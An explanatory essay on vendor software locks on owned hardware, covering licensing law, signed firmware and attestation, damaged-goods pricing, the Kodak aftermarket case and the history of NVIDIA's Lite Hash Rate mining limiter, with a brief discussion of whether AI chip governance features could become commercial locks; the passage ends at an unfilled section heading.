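# Vendor software locks on owned hardware, and whether AI chip governance features would become commercial locks

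## What is a software lock on hardware that someone already owns?

A software lock on owned hardware is a restriction in a product's code on what buyers can do with the product after they have paid for it. In February 2021 the chip company NVIDIA announced one for a new graphics card, the GeForce RTX 3060. The card's driver, the program a computer uses to operate the card, detects the calculations that mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cuts the mining speed by about half. NVIDIA said it wanted to get the cards to people who play games (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*).

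A software lock is one kind of vendor lock, which is a technical, contractual or legal restriction that a maker uses to limit what owners can do with a product after sale. Consumer groups use "software tethering" to mean much the same thing. In an article from Case Western Reserve University, the law professor Aaron Perzanowski describes tethering as a business strategy in which a company makes a product it sells depend on the company for ordinary use.

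"After sale" refers to when a lock takes effect, which may be long after the maker designed it. NVIDIA put its limiter only on new cards, as the headline of PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* indicates, so a careful buyer could have known about it. Other owners get no warning. In 2024 Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, and 16 other groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission in a letter about restrictions imposed after purchase. Happiest Baby, which makes a $1,695 connected bassinet called the Snoo, moved some of its advertised features into a $19.99 monthly subscription. People who had already bought a Snoo for those features kept them, but anyone they sold it to would not get them. Spotify told owners of its $89.99 Car Thing that support would end 22 months after the device first went on sale.

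### The three layers of a lock

A lock can have a technical layer, a contractual layer and a legal layer. The technical layer, in the device itself, blocks uses the vendor forbids. The contractual layer is a licence in which the buyer agrees not to use the device in those ways. The legal layer is an anti-circumvention law, which makes it unlawful to break the technical layer. In the United States, the main one is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998.

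The Congressional Research Service's *Repair, Modification, or Resale of Software-Enabled Consumer Electronic Devices*, a 2016 report for members of Congress, describes Apple's dispute with Psystar, a company that sold unauthorised copies of Macintosh computers. Apple sold its operating system on a DVD so that Mac owners could upgrade. The licence prohibited installing it on other makers' computers, and a technical measure stopped it from working on them. Psystar used decryption to get round the measure and installed the system on its own machines. Apple sued in 2008, and the court found Psystar liable for copyright infringement and for violating the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).

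The layers have different weaknesses. A technical lock works on every unit, including those whose owners never read the licence, but one person who finds a way round it can tell everyone else. The maker can enforce a licence only against people it can identify and is willing to pursue, though American courts generally enforce terms that come in a software box or behind an "I agree" button unless ordinary contract law gives a reason not to. The anti-circumvention law partly addresses the technical lock's weakness by banning the sale of bypass tools as well as the bypass itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, someone who disables a lock may break this law even if they never copy the software or do anything else with it.

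Whether a maker relies on a contract or a technical lock also determines who has to act first in a dispute. To enforce a contract, the maker has to notice a breach and make a claim, and the customer can respond. With a technical lock, the restriction is already in force, so a customer who thinks it unfair has to seek a remedy. In *The Tethered Economy*, Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski's central worry about connected products is that automated enforcement replaces legal process, and that rights that contracts had only reduced may in practice disappear.

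### Why owning the device does not mean owning its software

Copyright law treats an object and the work recorded in it as separate property. Someone who buys a novel owns the paper and may resell it, but may not print more copies. The right to resell comes from what American lawyers call the first sale doctrine, and it belongs to the *owner* of a copy. Software companies therefore usually say they license their copies rather than sell them.

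The leading case is *Vernor v. Autodesk*, which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit decided in 2010. A firm had acquired ten licensed copies of the design program AutoCAD and later upgraded. The licence required the firm to destroy the old copies, but it sold them to Timothy Vernor, who listed them on eBay. The court held that a user is a licensee rather than an owner if the copyright holder says it is granting a licence, significantly restricts transfer of the software and imposes notable restrictions on its use. Under that test, the firm had never owned its copies and could not pass ownership to Vernor, so its sale to him and his resale both infringed Autodesk's copyright.

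By the same reasoning, someone who buys a coffee maker or a graphics card owns the hardware but only has permission to run the code inside. It is uncertain how far courts would take this. The Congressional Research Service found in 2016 that no court had yet decided whether reselling a device with its built-in software could infringe copyright, and the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2017) noted that the Second and Ninth Circuits use different tests for who owns a copy. Congress has also given machine owners some rights regardless of who owns the code. One provision lets them make the copy of the software that is created when the machine is switched on, if the purpose is maintenance or repair.

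None of those rights helps an owner whose device will not accept altered code.

### Signed firmware, device keys and remote attestation

Firmware is the low-level software stored on a device that starts and controls its hardware. Signed firmware is firmware that the device will run only if it carries a valid cryptographic signature, usually the maker's. The maker computes a short fingerprint of the firmware, called a hash, and signs it with a private key that it keeps secret. At start-up, the device computes the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing even one bit of the firmware changes the hash, so the check fails. An owner who reads the public key out of the chip still can't sign firmware, because a public key can only check signatures.

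According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), NVIDIA's two most widely deployed recent data center chip designs start up using only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the hardware prevents changes to that firmware until the next reset. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the start-up sequence by intercepting traffic between the driver and an H100, a Hopper chip. A small security processor starts first and checks the signature on an initial piece of firmware, which then checks the much larger program that manages the chip's resources. NVIDIA typically ships both pieces with its driver releases, so it can change how the chip behaves without changing the hardware.

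The signature requirement spread gradually. In 2014, the NVIDIA engineer Ritger told the developers of Nouveau, an open-source driver for NVIDIA cards, that certain functions of the new Maxwell generation would be available only to firmware that NVIDIA had signed (*NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, 2014). The list was short, but Ritger expected it to grow slowly, and suspected that the decision would "not be the most popular". Ritger also offered to work out a way for the project to redistribute NVIDIA's own firmware. Nouveau now uses that firmware to control clock speed automatically on Turing and newer cards.

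Signing settles what code a device will run. For a maker, or anyone else at a distance, to know *which* device is running it takes a device key and remote attestation, a cryptographic report by which a device proves to someone elsewhere what hardware it is and what software it runs. The internet's standards body, in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, gives the example of a bank whose system might refuse to deal with a computer that is not known to be in a good state. On an H100, as Gu and colleagues reconstruct it, the process goes as follows:

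1. During manufacture NVIDIA burns a secret key into the chip, different for each one and impossible to change. Only a security processor on the chip can read it. An accompanying certificate vouches that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA product.
2. At start-up the chip combines this secret with measurements of the firmware it has loaded, and derives a second key from the result.
3. A customer's software that wants to check the chip first traces its certificates back to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA server whether any of them has been revoked.
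4. If the certificates pass, the software asks for a report, which the chip signs with the second key. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of some component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.
5. The software then fetches the list of correct hashes from another NVIDIA server and compares. Any mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

Attestation by itself only produces a report, and someone else has to act on it. In NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's data while a rented chip processes it, the customer normally does this, because they want proof that the company running the data center cannot read the data. The result can take effect immediately. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which the chip releases the keys for a session only after the whole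 chain of certificates has been verified.

This benefits customers, and NVIDIA did not build it as a lock on them. But NVIDIA designed the system on the assumption that whoever physically holds the machine may be an attacker. Installing different firmware and rolling the software back to an older version both count as attacks, so an owner who wants to do either for innocent reasons meets the same defences. NVIDIA controls the root certificate, the revocation service and the list of approved hashes, so firmware that an owner wrote would not pass verification even if the chip could be made to run it. If the maker read the report instead of a cloud customer, it could withhold updates or services from any device whose report it did not accept. Both NVIDIA and Gu and colleagues say the system is not meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its wiring.

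### Binning

Some chips do less than a more expensive model because of manufacturing flaws. A chip may come out with a block that does not work or that fails at high speed. Instead of throwing it away, the maker turns off the bad block or lowers the speed and sells the chip as a cheaper model, which is called binning. From the outside, binning can look just like a lock, since both use a fuse or a firmware setting to turn something off. The difference is that without the restriction, a binned chip would malfunction, while a locked chip would do more.

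Real products can be harder to classify. Alongside the mining limiter, NVIDIA launched a separate line for professional miners, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP). Wuebbling wrote that these products did not meet the specifications for a GeForce card and so did not reduce the supply for gamers, which sounds like binning. But they also had no display outputs and ran at a lower peak voltage and frequency, which NVIDIA presented as choices for cooling and efficiency. A buyer has no easy way to tell how much of the difference comes from faults. A maker that runs short of faulty chips can also fill orders for the cheaper model by disabling parts of good ones, which is no longer binning.

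### Segmentation and lock-in

Makers have two main commercial reasons for locks. One is market segmentation, which means charging different groups of buyers different prices for similar goods. The mining limiter fits this description, though it may have had other purposes too. It made the gaming card a poor buy for miners, and the same announcement offered miners a separate product.

The other is lock-in, a state in which leaving a supplier costs a customer so much that the supplier can raise prices or worsen terms. The Congressional Research Service gives the examples of printers that reject other companies' toner, coffee makers that reject unlicensed pods, and phones that will not connect to a rival carrier's network. Manufacturers block generic toner and pods because they are usually cheaper.

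The difference between segmentation and lock-in matters because buyers can protect themselves more easily from segmentation. It happens mostly at the time of sale, when buyers can see the versions and their prices and walk away. Lock-in takes effect after they have paid. A buyer could in principle work out a printer's lifetime cost in advance, but Hoofnagle and colleagues point out how difficult this is, because the buyer would need to know what the service will cost later, what the product will work with, and whether data can be moved elsewhere. They compare the customers of tethered products to captive visitors in an amusement park.

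### Function creep and AI chips

A restriction built for one purpose can end up serving another. This is usually called function creep, the extension of a system to purposes that nobody agreed to when they adopted it. According to *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021), hundreds of publications a year used the phrase before anyone wrote a paper on the concept. The paper defines it more narrowly than everyday use does, as a change in a data-processing system's proper purpose that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. Adding a function openly, after a debate, would not count. The change looks like a little more of the same but is a change of kind, so people never have the argument they should have had about it.

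That worry now extends to AI chip governance features, which are functions in a chip or its firmware that verify or enforce rules about who may use the chip, where and for what. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has argued for developing them, mainly to catch smuggling and make export controls more precise. The designs in CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) include a location check, which uses the time a chip takes to answer a distant server to calculate the farthest it could be from that server, and an operating licence, which the chip uses up as it computes and needs in order to keep running at full speed or at all. CNAS cites the iPhone's control over which applications an owner can install as a working precedent, and notes that some firms already sell chips with licences that let them turn off features remotely. In *The threat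 of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra opposes the whole idea because of this likeness, arguing that such controls belong to the same family as the locks on digital films and music and might end up mainly protecting commercial interests, whatever their official purpose. A vendor that signs a chip's firmware and issues its licences could use them to enforce an export rule, or to charge one customer more than another. Whether vendors would use them to set prices this way, and what could stop them, depends a good deal on how they have used the locks they already have.

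## Why would a company make its own product worse?

A company can profit by selling a worse version of its product at a lower price to buyers who would refuse the full price, because the lower quality keeps other buyers from switching to it. Economists call this version a damaged good when the company has degraded it deliberately, often at extra cost. Deneckere and McAfee (1996) set out the theory in *Damaged Goods* and argued that the practice can leave the company and all its customers better off.

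### The slowed printer and the switched-off coprocessor

The standard example is the LaserPrinter E, which IBM introduced in May 1990. It printed 5 pages a minute, half the speed of IBM's ordinary LaserPrinter, and sold for about 60% of the price. McAfee (2001), in a draft textbook on business strategy, quotes a reviewer who opened one up and found that its controller differed from the faster model's only in having five more chips. IBM had paid to add these chips, which in effect made the printer wait between steps.

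The two printers may not have been quite identical. Tech Monitor reported at the launch that the E used a five-page-a-minute engine from Okidata. But it also reported that the E could be converted into the ten-page model, which fits better with the story of the extra chips.

Intel did something similar in 1991 with its 486 processor. The full version, the 486DX, had a built-in coprocessor for arithmetic with decimals. The cheaper 486SX was essentially the same chip with the coprocessor turned off. Tredennick (1991), writing in the newsletter Microprocessor Report, gave the prices as $588 for the DX and $258 for the SX, and called the scheme "blatantly avaricious". SX owners who later wanted the coprocessor could buy an upgrade for $799, the 487SX, which was itself a complete 486. Buying the SX and then the upgrade therefore cost $1,057, compared with $588 for the DX.

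Someone who claimed to have worked on the 486 said that Intel had built in a way to disable the coprocessor permanently after manufacture, and used it on working chips to make the SX. Nobody can officially confirm this, but it is more plausible than the persistent rumour that SX chips were rejects with faulty coprocessors, which would make the SX a case of binning rather than damage. The OS/2 Museum's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Wikipedia* points out that the rumour doesn't fit the dates. Intel was shipping the DX in volume by late 1989, and faults would have been most common in the following 18 months, when there was no SX to sell the faulty chips as.

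Intel may also have had a competitor in mind. *486SX vs 486DX*, a hobbyist's history, links the SX to AMD's new copy of Intel's previous processor, the 386. Selling a cheap damaged version lets an established firm respond to a new competitor by cutting prices at the bottom of the market without cutting them at the top. *Entry, Product Line Expansion, and Predation* (Denicolò, Polo and Zanchettin, 2010) studies an Italian company, Tourist-Caronte, that began supplying a damaged good after a rival entered its market. It concludes that the tactic can be predatory but can also be an innocent response. The damaged good increases competition at the cheap end of the market, which reduces the company's earnings on the full version, but it also takes business from the newcomer.

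### A market where nobody loses

Suppose a chip maker with no close competitor sells to data centers and to gamers, and each buyer wants one chip. Slowing the chip down costs the maker an extra 10.

| | Full chip | Damaged chip |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to make | 200 | 210 |
| Worth to a data center | 1,000 | 500 |
| Worth to a gamer | 400 | 380 |

There are 40 data centers and 60 gamers. If the maker sells only the full chip and charges 1,000, only the data centers buy, and the profit is 40 × (1,000 − 200) = 32,000. If it charges 400, everyone buys, and the profit is 100 × (400 − 200) = 20,000. Any price in between loses the gamers and earns less from the data centers. So the maker charges 1,000 and sells only to the data centers.

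Now the maker adds the damaged chip. A gamer will pay at most 380 for it, so that is its price. But nothing stops a data center from ordering one too. It would get something worth 500 for 380, a gain of 120. It will buy the full chip, at a price *p*, only if it gains at least as much that way:

1,000 − *p* ≥ 500 − 380, which means *p* ≤ 880.

If the full chip cost 881, a data center would gain 119 from it and 120 from the damaged chip, so it would buy the damaged one. At 880 the two gains are equal, and economists usually assume that the buyer then takes the full chip. A maker that didn't want to rely on that assumption could charge 879. Gamers value the full chip at 400, so they wouldn't buy it at any of these prices.

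The profit is 40 × (880 − 200) = 27,200 from data centers and 60 × (380 − 210) = 10,200 from gamers, for a total of 37,400, which is 5,400 more than before. Each data center now gains 120 instead of nothing, because the maker had to cut the full chip's price to keep data centers from buying the damaged one. The gamers pay exactly what the damaged chip is worth to them, so they are as well off as when they had no chip.

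Total surplus (the maker's profit plus the buyers' gains) rises from 32,000 to 42,200. The change helps some people and harms no one, which economists call a Pareto improvement.

### The same chips in a different market

If there are instead 20 data centers and 80 gamers, with everything else as before, selling only the full chip at 1,000 earns 20 × 800 = 16,000, while selling it at 400 earns 100 × 200 = 20,000. The maker now chooses 400, and everyone gets a full chip. Each data center pays 400 for something worth 1,000 to it and gains 600.

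The prices of the two versions are still 880 and 380, since they depend on what the chips are worth to each buyer, not on how many buyers there are. The maker earns 20 × 680 = 13,600 from data centers and 80 × 170 = 13,600 from gamers. The total of 27,200 is more than 20,000, so the maker sells both versions. But each data center's gain falls from 600 to 120, and the gamers gain nothing in either case.

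Total surplus was 20 × (1,000 − 200) + 80 × (400 − 200) = 32,000. It is now 20 × (1,000 − 200) + 80 × (380 − 210) = 29,600. The difference of 2,400 is wasted, because each of the 80 gamers' chips is worth 20 less and costs 10 more to make. The data centers lose 9,600 in total, of which the maker gets 7,200.

If the number of buyers stays at 100, damaging the chip raises the maker's profit whenever between 6 and 58 of them are data centers. With 26 or more data centers, nobody is worse off. With 24 or fewer, the data centers are worse off, because the maker would otherwise have sold the full chip to everyone at 400.

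So the effect on welfare depends on whether the damaged version brings in new buyers. In *Damaged Durable Goods*, Hahn (2002) proved that in a market with two groups of buyers, a profitable damaged good harms no one if the maker would otherwise serve only the group that pays more. If the maker would have served both groups anyway, the effect on welfare is the opposite. Hahn mentions this case in a footnote, calls it uninteresting, and says Deneckere and McAfee passed over it too. But it matters to buyers, because it applies when a maker puts a lock on a kind of product that both groups already buy at one price.

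### What kind of damage pays

Not every defect will do. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, worked out the exact condition for a maker whose two versions cost the same, *c*. Let *v* be what the full version is worth to a buyer and λ(*v*) what the damaged version is worth to the same buyer. The maker should look at the ratio

(λ(*v*) − *c*) / (*v* − *c*).

Selling both versions pays if the damage removes a larger share of the product's value for buyers who value it more, at least among those whose valuation is near the price the maker would charge for the full version alone. If that share is the same for all buyers, or shrinks throughout as their valuation rises, the maker should sell only one version.

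The damaged chip in the example keeps 95% of its value for gamers but only 50% for data centers. If it kept 95% for both, a data center would value it at 950 and gain 570 by buying it at 380. The maker could then charge no more than 430 for the full chip without losing data centers to the damaged one. With 40 data centers and 60 gamers, the profit would be 19,400, far below the 32,000 from selling only the full chip.

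Airlines found an effective way to make cheap tickets worse by requiring a Saturday night away. The rule hardly bothers holidaymakers, but people travelling for work want to be home by the weekend. McAfee's ideal is a damaged version worth no more to high-paying buyers than to low-paying ones. If the damaged chip were worth only 380 to a data center, the data center would gain nothing by buying it at that price, and the maker could charge the full 1,000 for the undamaged one. Software can get close to this ideal because it can restrict a single use, as NVIDIA's mining limiter did. A more precise lock reduces the discount the maker must offer on the undamaged version to keep high-paying buyers from switching.

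Chips also last for years, which gives the maker another reason to damage some of them. Once the maker has sold full chips to data centers at 1,000, it would like to cut the price to 400 and sell to gamers too. Data centers that expect this will wait for the lower price. But if gamers have already bought the damaged chip, they would pay only about 20 more for the full one, which costs 200 to make, so the maker has no reason to cut its price and data centers have no reason to wait. Hahn found that makers of durable goods are more likely to damage them for this reason, and that the result is more often bad for society, because gamers would otherwise have got the full chip a little later. According to *Damaged durable goods, upgrades, and the Coase conjecture* (2018), this works only if owners of the damaged version cannot upgrade. If an upgrade costs the maker almost nothing, as with a software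 key, the maker would again have a reason to cut its price.

### Why the damage has to be hard to undo

Selling everyone the same full chip, at 1,000 for data centers and 400 for gamers, would be simpler and more profitable. With 40 data centers and 60 gamers, this would earn 44,000. McAfee's textbook gives two reasons why companies often can't do it. They don't know what each buyer is willing to pay, and the buyers who would pay most have reason to hide it. Buyers who get the low price can also resell to those who face the high one, which economists call arbitrage.

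Some products are naturally hard to resell. Gravel is too heavy to ship again for a small profit, and nobody can move a landscaper's work to a neighbourhood where it would sell for more. Other sellers deter resale with threats. McAfee writes that Saudi Arabia charges less for oil in some regions and will cut off a buyer who tries to profit from the difference. A graphics card is naturally easy to resell because it is small, valuable and standardised, and a gamer can ship it to a data center.

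Damaging the card solves the problem of resale, because a data center has little use for a damaged card, but only as long as the data center can't repair it. Suppose undoing the damage costs *r* per chip. A data center can then buy the damaged chip for 380 and repair it, so it will never pay more than 380 + *r* for the undamaged version. To charge 880, the maker needs a lock that costs at least 500 to break. If breaking it is free, the price of the full chip falls to 380, and selling two versions earns only 17,400.

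Some real locks are much harder to break than others. Sharp sold two DVD players in the United States, and only the more expensive one could officially play European discs. The cheaper one could play them too, but a plastic cover on the remote control hid the necessary button, so owners cut a hole in the cover. Sony protected its MiniDiscs more carefully. Its 60-minute disc was a 74-minute disc with an instruction not to use the last 14 minutes, stored in an area that resellers could not overwrite.

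With a software lock, the maker can also undo the damage itself, remotely. The University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) describes how Tesla put the same battery in cars sold with 60 and 75 kilowatt-hours of capacity. When people in Florida had to evacuate in 2017, Tesla unlocked the larger capacity for owners of the smaller version.

Breaking such a lock doesn't always help buyers. With 40 data centers and 60 gamers, if data centers could unlock the damaged chip for less than 365, the maker would earn more by withdrawing it and going back to a single price of 1,000. The gamers would get nothing, and the data centers would lose their discount of 120. With 20 data centers and 80 gamers, if buyers could bypass the lock for free, the maker would go back to selling everyone the full chip at 400, and total surplus would recover.

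### Cheap machines and dear supplies

A maker that relies on lock-in sells or rents out a machine cheaply and earns its profit in the aftermarket, meaning the parts, supplies and service the machine needs later. In the early twentieth century, IBM rented out tabulating machines for very little and required customers to use IBM punch cards, which it sold at $1 per thousand, much more than they cost to make. Printer cartridges are a modern equivalent.

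McAfee treats IBM's punch-card requirement as a form of segmentation. The customers who valued the machines most also used the most cards, so they paid the most, without IBM having to identify them in advance. The Supreme Court struck down the practice in 1936 as illegal tying, which means requiring customers who buy one product to take another. Such a restriction can both sort customers by what they will pay and keep them from leaving.

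Suppose a copier has four good years left, and replacing it now would cost its owner 4,000, counting the new machine, retraining and lost time. The owner will pay up to 1,000 a year above the competitive price for service. The maker can charge that much only if nobody else offers the service for less, so it has to keep independent repairers out. It can refuse to sell them parts, or fit a lock that rejects parts from other suppliers.

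### Does competition for the first sale protect buyers?

The leading US case on this is the Supreme Court's *Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services, Inc.* (1992). Kodak made copiers and microfilm equipment. After independent firms began to service these machines, Kodak limited the firms' access to replacement parts. Eighteen of them sued in 1987, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ISO Litigation Legacy of Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services* (2012). Their evidence indicated that Kodak would sell parts to customers only if they agreed not to buy service from the independents. Kodak controlled nearly all the parts for its machines and between 80% and 95% of the service.

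Kodak argued that none of this could harm buyers, because it faced competition in selling the machines. If it overcharged for repairs, people would buy copiers from someone else. This is a serious argument. Suppose every copier maker expects to earn an extra 2,000 from each customer in later repairs. Each will be willing to sell its machines for up to 2,000 less to win that customer. If competition is strong enough, buyers pay the same in total as they would with cheaper repairs and more expensive copiers. The US government also urged the Court to decide in Kodak's favour.

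The US Supreme Court ruled against Kodak by six votes to three. The majority treated Kodak's theory as a claim about how buyers behave, which evidence could contradict. There was no sign that sales of Kodak's machines had fallen after it raised its service prices, and the Court gave reasons why they might not. Buyers may find it hard to work out what a machine will cost over its life, and existing owners may find it expensive to switch. A maker can also give good terms to the well-informed customers it might lose while overcharging the others.

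The decision meant only that the independents were entitled to a trial, not that Kodak had broken the law. Some lawyers, many of them sympathetic to the Chicago School of economics, have played it down for that reason. FindLaw's *If Kodak is Just a “Summary Judgment Case”* argues in reply that less than half of the opinion was about the standard for going to trial, and that the rest clarified important rules of law. The dissenting justices feared a flood of lawsuits. Kodak had similarly warned that courts would frighten companies out of practices that help competition. The majority answered that Kodak's policy on parts did not always, or almost always, help competition.

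The economic objection to the decision is that later profits pay for cheaper machines, so a court that looks only at repair prices will see an overcharge where there is none. But competition for the first sale may be too weak to make companies pass those profits on to buyers. McAfee points out that when a company locks in its customers, its rivals gain less from low prices and tend to charge more too. Frequent-flyer schemes had this effect, and American Airlines benefited when other airlines copied its scheme.

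The argument is also weaker when the restriction comes after the sale, because a buyer gets the discount only if the seller was already counting on the later profits when it set the price of the machine. Anyone who bought a Kodak copier while independent repairers could still get parts had no reason to expect a discount for losing that option, and could not ask for one afterward. Kodak had to change how it supplied parts, but a maker that can send new firmware to machines it has already sold can change the terms for all their owners at once.

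## How did NVIDIA's mining limiter work, and what did it achieve?

NVIDIA announced a mining limiter for the RTX 3060 in February 2021, during a severe shortage of graphics cards. The limiter became known as Lite Hash Rate (LHR), and NVIDIA later built it into most of its GeForce RTX 30 cards.

In early 2021 an RTX 3090 could earn a miner about $15 a day, according to *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021). Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes straight from distributors, leaving few for the shops.

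### What mining demands of a card

At that time, the Ethereum network paid people for guessing numbers. Xing (2025) explains in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* that a miner's card combines a trial number with data from the next block of transactions. The card uses the result to pick a place in a table of about 4 gigabytes, reads a page there and mixes it into the result. After doing this 64 times, the card checks whether the final number is below a threshold. If so, the miner can claim a reward. The hash rate is the number of trials a card makes per second, usually given in millions (MH/s).

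All this reading makes memory speed the bottleneck, rather than arithmetic. Each page is 128 bytes, so each trial reads 8,192 bytes. The CMP 170HX, a mining card that NVIDIA released later in 2021, makes 164 million trials a second, so it reads about 1,343 gigabytes a second, 90% of what its memory can deliver.

### How the driver recognised mining

Wuebbling wrote only that the driver detects "specific attributes" of the Ethereum algorithm. The memory traffic is a likely candidate, because few other programs constantly read small pieces from random places in such a large table. A reader commenting on Smith and Cutress's article suggested this at the time. The driver also checked the width of the card's connection to the rest of the computer, probably because miners often attach many cards to one machine through narrow connections. It is also unclear how the driver halved the speed; Smith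 and Cutress did not know whether it lowered the card's clock frequency or kept half of the hardware from doing the work.

Capping a chip's clock speed is much simpler than detecting mining, because the chip only has to compare one number with a limit. Another reader pointed to Intel processors that owners cannot run above their rated speed as proof that a maker can build a lock nobody gets past. Billy Tallis replied in the same discussion that a chip can easily measure its own clock, but that working out a program's purpose is "an entirely different kind of problem". A workload detector has to infer that purpose from a pattern, so it can slow down an innocent program that resembles mining or miss a mining program that someone has altered. Tallis compared the job to writing antivirus software and expected the detector to be overzealous.

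Ethereum was a fairly easy target, though. Its algorithm was public, and changing it would have required the whole network to switch or the currency to split in two. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019) describes a classifier that recognised mining from a processor's built-in event counters. It worked well on eleven cryptocurrencies, even with five-second samples. A miner could disguise the pattern by adding other operations, but these would lower the hash rate and therefore the profit. A detector may not have these advantages when chip use is less uniform than mining, as with the AI workloads that *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes to monitor through similar signals.

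### The "secure handshake" and NVIDIA's own mistake

NVIDIA first said that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter. It then told PC Gamer, more carefully, that "end users" could not remove it because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware (*Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*). The handshake relied on NVIDIA's existing signature checks, so the card would reject a driver that an owner had edited.

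Smith and Cutress doubted that the limit would last. Miners had a strong financial motive to remove it, and they needed only one working driver without the limit, which every RTX 3060 could then use.

In March 2021, less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, two German technology sites found that a new test driver from NVIDIA itself let the card mine at full speed. NVIDIA said that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it. But *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) points out that the driver carried a genuine NVIDIA signature, so the cards accepted it. The driver also had no expiry date, and too many people had copies for NVIDIA to stop it from being shared.

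The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while most large mining operations used Linux, and because the check on the card's connection still worked. Smith estimated that a card without the limit could make about $5 a day in profit, so at the official price of $329 it would pay for itself in 66 days. Halving the hash rate would at least double that time.

The handshake had worked as NVIDIA's second statement promised, since no owner had removed the limit. But it only protected the driver against changes by others, so it did not guard against NVIDIA's own mistakes.

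### New cards and a new label

PC Gamer thought it fair that NVIDIA had not limited the cards it had already sold, since mining was legal and some owners had bought their cards for it. It added that slowing those cards after sale might have led to legal trouble. Smith and Cutress gave a more practical reason: owners of older cards already had drivers without the limit and could keep using them. NVIDIA's decision to spare older cards is therefore weak evidence of what a vendor would do if its products needed up-to-date software to run.

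In May 2021 NVIDIA extended the limit to three popular models, the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti. These had originally been sold without the limit, so two cards with the same name could now mine at very different rates. NVIDIA's partners marked the new cards "Lite Hash Rate" or "LHR" on the box and in shop listings, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Buyers could therefore learn of the limit before they paid, whereas Kodak's existing customers had already bought their equipment when their access to independent repair shrank.

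NVIDIA revised the limiter after the March mistake and used a third version in two models released in 2022. According to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*, the boxes said "LHR" without a version number. A buyer who cared about mining therefore could not tell from the label how strong the restriction was.

NVIDIA did not put the limiter on the RTX 3090, even though it mined faster than any other card in the range. TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked* says the company considered the card too expensive to attract miners.

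### Miners undo the limit

In August 2021, about three months after the relabelled cards began to ship, mining software brought them to roughly 70% of their full speed. In May 2022, the company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on every limited model except the two newest, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. A Polish site confirmed this on an RTX 3080 Ti, which reached 117 MH/s instead of 85 to 88. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reported mixed results from users of other cards. NiceHash soon brought the two newest models to 90% of full speed.

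The revised limiter kept cards below their full mining speed for about a year, a substantial part of the period in which mining paid well.

Between those two releases, criminals tried to make NVIDIA itself remove the limit. In February 2022, a group calling itself Lapsus$ said it had broken into the company's systems and copied a terabyte of data. The group did not ask for money at first. According to the security company Sophos, it demanded that NVIDIA release firmware removing the limit from all RTX 30 cards, and threatened to publish the company's hardware files otherwise. It also claimed to be selling its own unlocking tool, for which it later wanted $1 million. Sophos noted that the demand conflicted with the sale, because nobody would buy the tool if NVIDIA lifted the limit for everyone.

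*Nvidia hackers allegedly attempting to blackmail company into open-sourcing GPU drivers* (The Daily Swig, 2022) reports the group's next demand, that NVIDIA publish the source code of its drivers. NVIDIA confirmed to The Daily Swig that the attackers had taken employees' credentials and some proprietary information. The limiter stayed in place for another seven months. But the first demand made sense only because NVIDIA could change cards it had already sold, so one company under pressure could have unlocked them for everybody.

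### NVIDIA lifts the limit

On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that does not need mining, an event known as the Merge. About a month later, a Reddit user noticed that NVIDIA's newest Windows and Linux drivers no longer slowed mining, according to *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* (Shilov, 2022). NVIDIA had made no announcement.

PC Gamer, in *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022), tested the driver that removed the limiter by mining Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with an algorithm nearly identical to Ethereum's, on an RTX 3080 Ti. The card mined at 75 MH/s with an old driver and at over 103 MH/s with the new one. The old speed was about 73% of the new one, rather than the half that the limiter was meant to allow, which fits with the partial workarounds that mining programs had by then.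 Neither speed was profitable, because at that month's energy prices a card would have needed about 600 MH/s to come close to breaking even.

NVIDIA probably removed the limiter because the code no longer had a purpose and the company did not want to maintain it. Some people suspected that NVIDIA wanted to sell leftover cards to miners, but PC Gamer thought this made little sense because there were hardly any miners left to sell to.

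The update came too late to help owners much, because a card bought in 2021 got its full mining speed back only after mining had stopped being profitable. NVIDIA chose the date, and owners didn't have to agree to the change or send their cards in. The handshake with the chip prevented other people from changing the limit, but NVIDIA could still change it. One commenter on Shilov's article had heard so much about the handshake that they felt deceived on learning a driver could remove the limit. Another replied that NVIDIA had described it as a driver limit from the start.

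### The mining cards

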